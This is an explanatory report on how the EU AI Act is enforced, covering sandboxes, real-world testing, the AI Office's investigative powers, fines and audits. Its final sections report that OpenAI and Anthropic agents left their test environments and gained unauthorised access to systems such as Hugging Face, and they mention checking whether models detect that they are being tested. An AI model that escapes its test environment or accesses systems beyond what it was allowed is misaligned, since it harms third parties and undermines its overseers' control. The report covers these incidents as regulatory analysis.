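In a regulatory sandbox, a public authority helps a company develop and test an AI system under an agreed plan before the system is released. The amended Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires each member state to have at least one sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027, alone or with other states. The AI Office may also set up a sandbox for the systems it supervises. Data protection authorities take part if a system processes personal data.

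A company that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith faces no fines under the Act, but remains liable for harm to other people. At the end, the authority writes an exit report, which assessors can count in the company's favour. The report does not replace a conformity assessment, and it may be negative, as Legal AIR's *Spain legislates the EU's first AI Act regulatory sandbox* warns.

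Spain completed the first pilot in June 2026. It had selected twelve high-risk systems from six sectors, including employment, biometrics and healthcare products. Participants went through simulated conformity assessments and tested their systems for robustness, error rates and demographic bias, according to *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025), an announcement by AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. Forty independent experts supported them, according to one of AESIA's guides.

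Eleven systems finished Spain's AI sandbox. Its main public product is a set of 16 guides that other companies can use while they wait for harmonised standards. *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026), from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, reports the number of participants and the stages they completed. It gives no test results and does not state how many systems showed bias, how many failed a test at first, or why one did not finish.

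Germany's pilot was much smaller, with two medical device companies taking part for about five months. Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that led the project with two partners, says in its final report, *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project* (2026), that the authorities ran no technical tests because both products were at an early stage and neither company had test data it could lawfully use. The companies received legal guidance, mainly on how the AI Act overlaps with medical device law and the GDPR. The report recommends that authorities check whether suitable data exist before they admit a project.

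Sandboxes may also differ in strictness. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) warns that uneven resources could lead companies to choose less strict ones. The Commission must adopt common rules to limit these differences, but had not done so when the briefing was published in April. Until exit reports follow a common format, an assessor should ask which tests the authority ran and which it only discussed.

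### Testing with real people before release

A company can also test a high-risk system under real conditions outside a sandbox. Article 60 originally allowed this only for the uses in Annex III. The amendment extended it to products such as medical devices and toys, and Article 60a lets member states allow similar tests for AI in vehicles, aircraft and machinery.

The company first needs a plan that sets out the aims, method, place, participants, duration and monitoring of the test. The market surveillance authority must approve the plan, but its silence for 30 days counts as approval unless national law rules this out. The main safeguards are:

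- The company registers the test in the EU database.
- The test lasts no longer than six months, with one possible extension of six more.
- Participants give informed consent, with limited exceptions for law enforcement, and can withdraw at any time and have their data deleted.
- Qualified people oversee the test, and vulnerable participants receive suitable protection.
- People can reverse or disregard the system's outputs.

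The last safeguard is hard to meet in hiring. If the screening assistant ranks an applicant too low and the employer fills the vacancy, nobody can fully undo the decision. The firm could avoid this by having recruiters decide without seeing the assistant's scores. This protects applicants and shows how the assistant handles real CVs, but not how recruiters react to its rankings.

To find that out, the firm could show recruiters the scores for a random half of the vacancies and have a second recruiter review every rejection before it becomes final. The firm would need a large trial, because applicants for the same vacancy face the same recruiter and their results are not independent. If m is the number of applicants per vacancy and ρ the correlation between their results, the effective sample is:

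Effective sample = applicants ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

With 200 vacancies, 50 applicants for each and a correlation of 0.05 among applicants for the same vacancy, the 10,000 applicants provide as much information as about 2,900 independent ones. Applicants who refuse consent may also differ from those who agree.

Few firms will have a reason to run such a trial soon. Until December 2027, the screening firm can release its assistant without meeting the high-risk requirements, so it can observe real recruiters by selling them the product. A trial could show whom employers invited and hired, but even one lasting a year could show little about whether the people they rejected would have done the job well.

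## How authorities check a provider's evidence

A provider keeps most of the evidence it collects in its own files until an authority asks for it. The Commission can already demand these files from providers of general-purpose models, but authorities will have little to demand from providers of high-risk systems before December 2027.

### Checking a model

Only the Commission can enforce the duties for general-purpose models, and it does so through the AI Office. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It must state the purpose of the request, set a deadline and warn the provider of the fines for a false answer. Companies that build on a model can also prompt an inquiry by complaining to the AI Office under Article 89. The CV-screening firm can do this if its supplier withholds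 information it owes.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the scientific panel, without having to show that the provider's documents fell short. For models released before August 2025, enforcement starts only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

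*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, allows the access to include the model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it and the ability to change the model's state while it runs. The Commission may ask for everything the provider's own employees can see. It may also make the provider switch off any logging of the evaluation so that the company cannot read the test questions.

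With this access, the AI Office could take a test from a Model Report and repeat it on the model version with the fewest safeguards, instead of relying on a few sample outputs. It could also check for signs that the model detects that it is being tested.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to check a provider's evidence. When it judges their independence, it must consider shared ownership or staff, earlier appointments, and contracts with any model provider during at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically exclude an expert. If it did, the Commission would lose many of the best candidates, because outsiders usually learn to test advanced models by working with the companies that make them.

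Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The power to request compliance does not mention Article 55, which contains the systemic-risk duties. The Commission can request that a provider reduce a systemic risk only after it has evaluated the model and found a serious and substantiated concern. The provider can avoid such a request by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

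In urgent cases, the implementing regulation also allows interim measures, including a ban on offering the model, if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the law. A provider might challenge this in court because the Commission based the regulation on its powers to set detailed arrangements for evaluations under Article 92 and fines under Article 101, and neither article mentions interim measures. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model.

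While the rules were still in draft, CCIA Europe (2026), an association of technology companies, called for stronger rights of defence and better protection of the models. The final rules give a provider at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. That is short for a dispute about months of technical tests. The security concern is also reasonable, because every additional person with access to a model's weights is another possible source of a leak. The experts must follow security protocols, and the Commission could reduce the risk further by running its tests on the provider's own computers.

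### Who supervises which system

National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises most systems built on a model from the same corporate group as the system's provider, and those in very large online platforms or search engines.

| Product | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| The model company's chatbot, or a hiring tool it builds on its own model | AI Office |
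| An image generator inside a very large online platform, whoever made the model | AI Office |
| The CV-screening assistant, which another firm built on the model | National authority |
| A medical device that the model company builds on its own model | National authority |
| A credit-scoring system that a bank builds on its own model | National financial supervisor |
| A system used by an EU institution | European Data Protection Supervisor |

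National authorities also still supervise systems for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and systems that police or border authorities provide, even if the system's provider also developed the model.

The division of supervision depends on ownership as well as risk. If the model company bought the screening firm, the AI Office would take over supervision of the assistant even if the product stayed the same, while national authorities would still supervise the employers that use it. If an employer's own settings made the assistant unfair, the AI Office and the national authority would each see only part of the problem unless they worked together, as Article 75 requires.

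A national authority that suspects a fault in a system the AI Office supervises can send the Office a reasoned request. The Office has four months to say whether it will act, and may decline if it gives reasons. If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, the Office can obtain that information and must pass on what it considers relevant within 30 days. This could help an authority check the screening assistant.

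When an AI system is part of a very large platform, EU legislators want authorities to start with the risk assessments and audits that the platform must already complete under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act, but authorities may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

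### Data, source code and inspections

Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities full access to the documentation of a high-risk system and to its training, validation and testing data, as far as they need it. They can see the source code only if they make a reasoned request, they need the code to assess conformity, and checks based on the data and documents have failed or proved insufficient.

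Source code is less useful for a generative product than for ordinary software. An authority might see from the screening assistant's code that it removes employment dates, but not why the model scores one applicant above another. It would learn more by running its own CVs through the assistant. Access to data is also limited, because Article 4a requires the firm to delete its applicants' sensitive data once it has corrected a bias. An authority that checks a year later may find a table of results without the group labels used to produce it.

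For the systems it supervises, the AI Office has these powers and several others under Articles 75a to 75c. It can:

- demand access to a system and an explanation of how it works;
- order a company to preserve data and documents;
- enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms;
- appoint outside experts and auditors;
- make a company's commitments binding, and reopen the case if the company breaks them;
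- impose daily penalties until a company obeys.

A company may ignore a simple request for information but must not answer it falsely. If the request is made by formal decision, the company must answer. Depending on national law, some inspections need approval from a national judge, who checks that the planned coercion is not arbitrary or excessive but may not question whether the investigation is necessary.

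The Act does not expressly give the AI Office a comparable power to inspect the premises of companies in their role as model providers. If the Office inspected a company's chatbot business, it might still find evidence about the model inside the chatbot. It could probably use that evidence, because Article 75a limits the use of the information to enforcing the Act, but not to a particular case. However, the Office can inspect only premises in the EU, and a developer may keep its servers and research staff elsewhere.

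When the AI Office finds a breach or accepts commitments for a system, it must publish the company's name and the main content of its decision. These decisions may give outsiders their first detailed view of evidence that companies otherwise keep confidential.

### How equality bodies obtain the evidence

A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination can turn to a national equality body. Under the amended Article 77, bodies that enforce fundamental rights can ask the market surveillance authority for any information or documents created or kept under the Act that they need for their work. The authority must give them access without undue delay and request the material from the provider or deployer if necessary.

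Before the amendment, an equality body could ask a company directly for this documentation, but only for high-risk uses in Annex III. The new version covers more systems but requires the equality body to go through an authority, which could delay a discrimination case if it is slow to act. Equality bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly.

The equality body can obtain only existing documents, and these will not settle a complaint about ethnic origin if the screening firm compared men and women but never tested Turkish names. In that case, Article 77 allows the body to ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of a high-risk system, in which the body must be closely involved. The body must keep what it learns confidential, so the applicant may never see the file, but the body can use it to decide whether the complaint deserves support.

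### Fines

Article 99 sets the maximum fines for AI systems, and Article 101 sets them for models. Each maximum is either a share of the company's worldwide annual turnover or a fixed amount. The higher figure applies to large companies, but under Article 99 the lower one applies to small and medium-sized companies. The table compares two fictional companies, a model provider with a turnover of €20 billion and a screening firm with a turnover of €8 million.

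| Breach | Maximum in the Act | Model company | Screening firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | 7% or €35 million | €1.4 billion | €560,000 |
| High-risk or marking duties | 3% or €15 million | €600 million | €240,000 |
| Incorrect or misleading information about a system | 1% or €7.5 million | €200 million | €80,000 |
| Duties for models, or incorrect or misleading information about a model | 3% or €15 million | €600 million | Does not apply |

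The firm's maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is 3% of its €8 million turnover, or €240,000, because this is less than €15 million. If it gave an authority false test results to hide that breach, the maximum fine for the false answer would be only €80,000. A dishonest firm might find that risk worth taking, although an authority that discovered both could presumably fine it for both. Model providers have less to gain from lying, because the two maximums are the same for them.

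Article 101 does not set a lower maximum fine for small companies. A start-up with its own general-purpose model and a turnover of €8 million could in theory face a fine of €15 million, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate and the Court of Justice can reduce or increase them.

Daily penalties for systems can reach 5% of average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million a day for the model company. Article 101 mentions periodic penalties in its rules for setting amounts, but does not expressly give the Commission power to impose them on model providers.

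### When an audit report helps or harms

An audit report can affect the size of a fine, and may determine whether a model provider is fined at all. The Commission can fine a model provider only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and must take into account the provider's commitments under a code of practice. When deciding on fines involving AI systems, authorities consider the provider's intent, cooperation and precautions, and whether it reported the breach itself.

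Suppose an auditor tells the screening firm in March 2028 that the gap between men and women is 6 points, twice the firm's own limit. The firm removes the instruction that causes the gap, repeats the test on new CVs and releases the corrected version in May. If an authority later finds a different fault, the firm can use the report and the new test to support its claim that it took care. But if the firm files the report away and keeps selling the old version, the authority can use the report as evidence that the firm knew about the gap.

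Some companies may decide it is safer not to look for bias. For a high-risk system that would be a mistake, because Article 9 requires testing and failing to test is itself a breach. The decision makes more sense for the provider of a general chatbot outside the high-risk class, who has no duty under the Act to look for bias. Authorities could weaken this incentive by clearly reducing fines for companies that find, report and correct their own faults.

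A company also cannot rely on its lawyers to keep a bad result secret. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), a competition case, the EU's Court of Justice held that legal privilege does not cover a company's communications with its in-house lawyers. Advice from an independent lawyer may be protected, but test logs that a provider must keep would be unlikely to become secret just because a lawyer received a copy.

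### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first known use of the Commission's powers concerns OpenAI and Anthropic agents that left their test environments. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access during cybersecurity tests.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that the AI Office had requested information on security, external evaluation and the monitoring of model use. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, adds that the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

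OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied to the Commission. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has confirmed nothing else. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, citing people familiar with the matter, that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. Reuters carried the news the same day, but the headline of its item in Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) attributes it to Bloomberg, so it is not a second confirmation. By 6 December, the Commission had announced no proceedings.

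Opening proceedings would mainly signal that the Commission is considering a fine. It would not establish that either company broke the law, and it would give the Commission few new investigative powers, since it can already request information and evaluate models. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents at all.

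The companies' replies may matter more than the formal step. If the replies leave questions about compliance open, Article 92 allows the AI Office to test the models itself. The earlier voluntary disclosures could not have met this condition, because it concerns information gathered under Article 91. The Office's questions also cover subjects that both companies, as signatories of the Code of Practice, should already have documented in their safety frameworks and Model Reports. If a company had to write its answers from scratch, that would raise doubts about those documents.

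### Does the AI Office have enough experts?

The AI Office must supervise the most advanced models and, since the amendment, many of the products built on them. It needs staff who can judge whether a test brought out a model's full abilities and whether the model detected that it was being tested. Even specialists disagree on these questions. The legislators wrote in recital 29 that the Commission should give the Office adequate resources, including enough permanent staff with technical expertise, and they added a similar requirement to Article 64. Neither provision changes the EU's budget procedure, so neither guarantees a particular number of posts.

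The Commission's implementing regulation partly addresses this by letting it bring in expertise when a case requires it. The Commission can keep a standing list of independent experts or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. For AI systems, the AI Office can also use investigators from national authorities, if those authorities agree. These arrangements could work well for a single evaluation, but permanent staff still have to decide which models to examine, ask the experts the right questions and defend the results in court.

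The AI Office can also recover its supervision costs from companies whose systems break the rules. That may help pay for successful cases, but not for routine checks that find nothing wrong.
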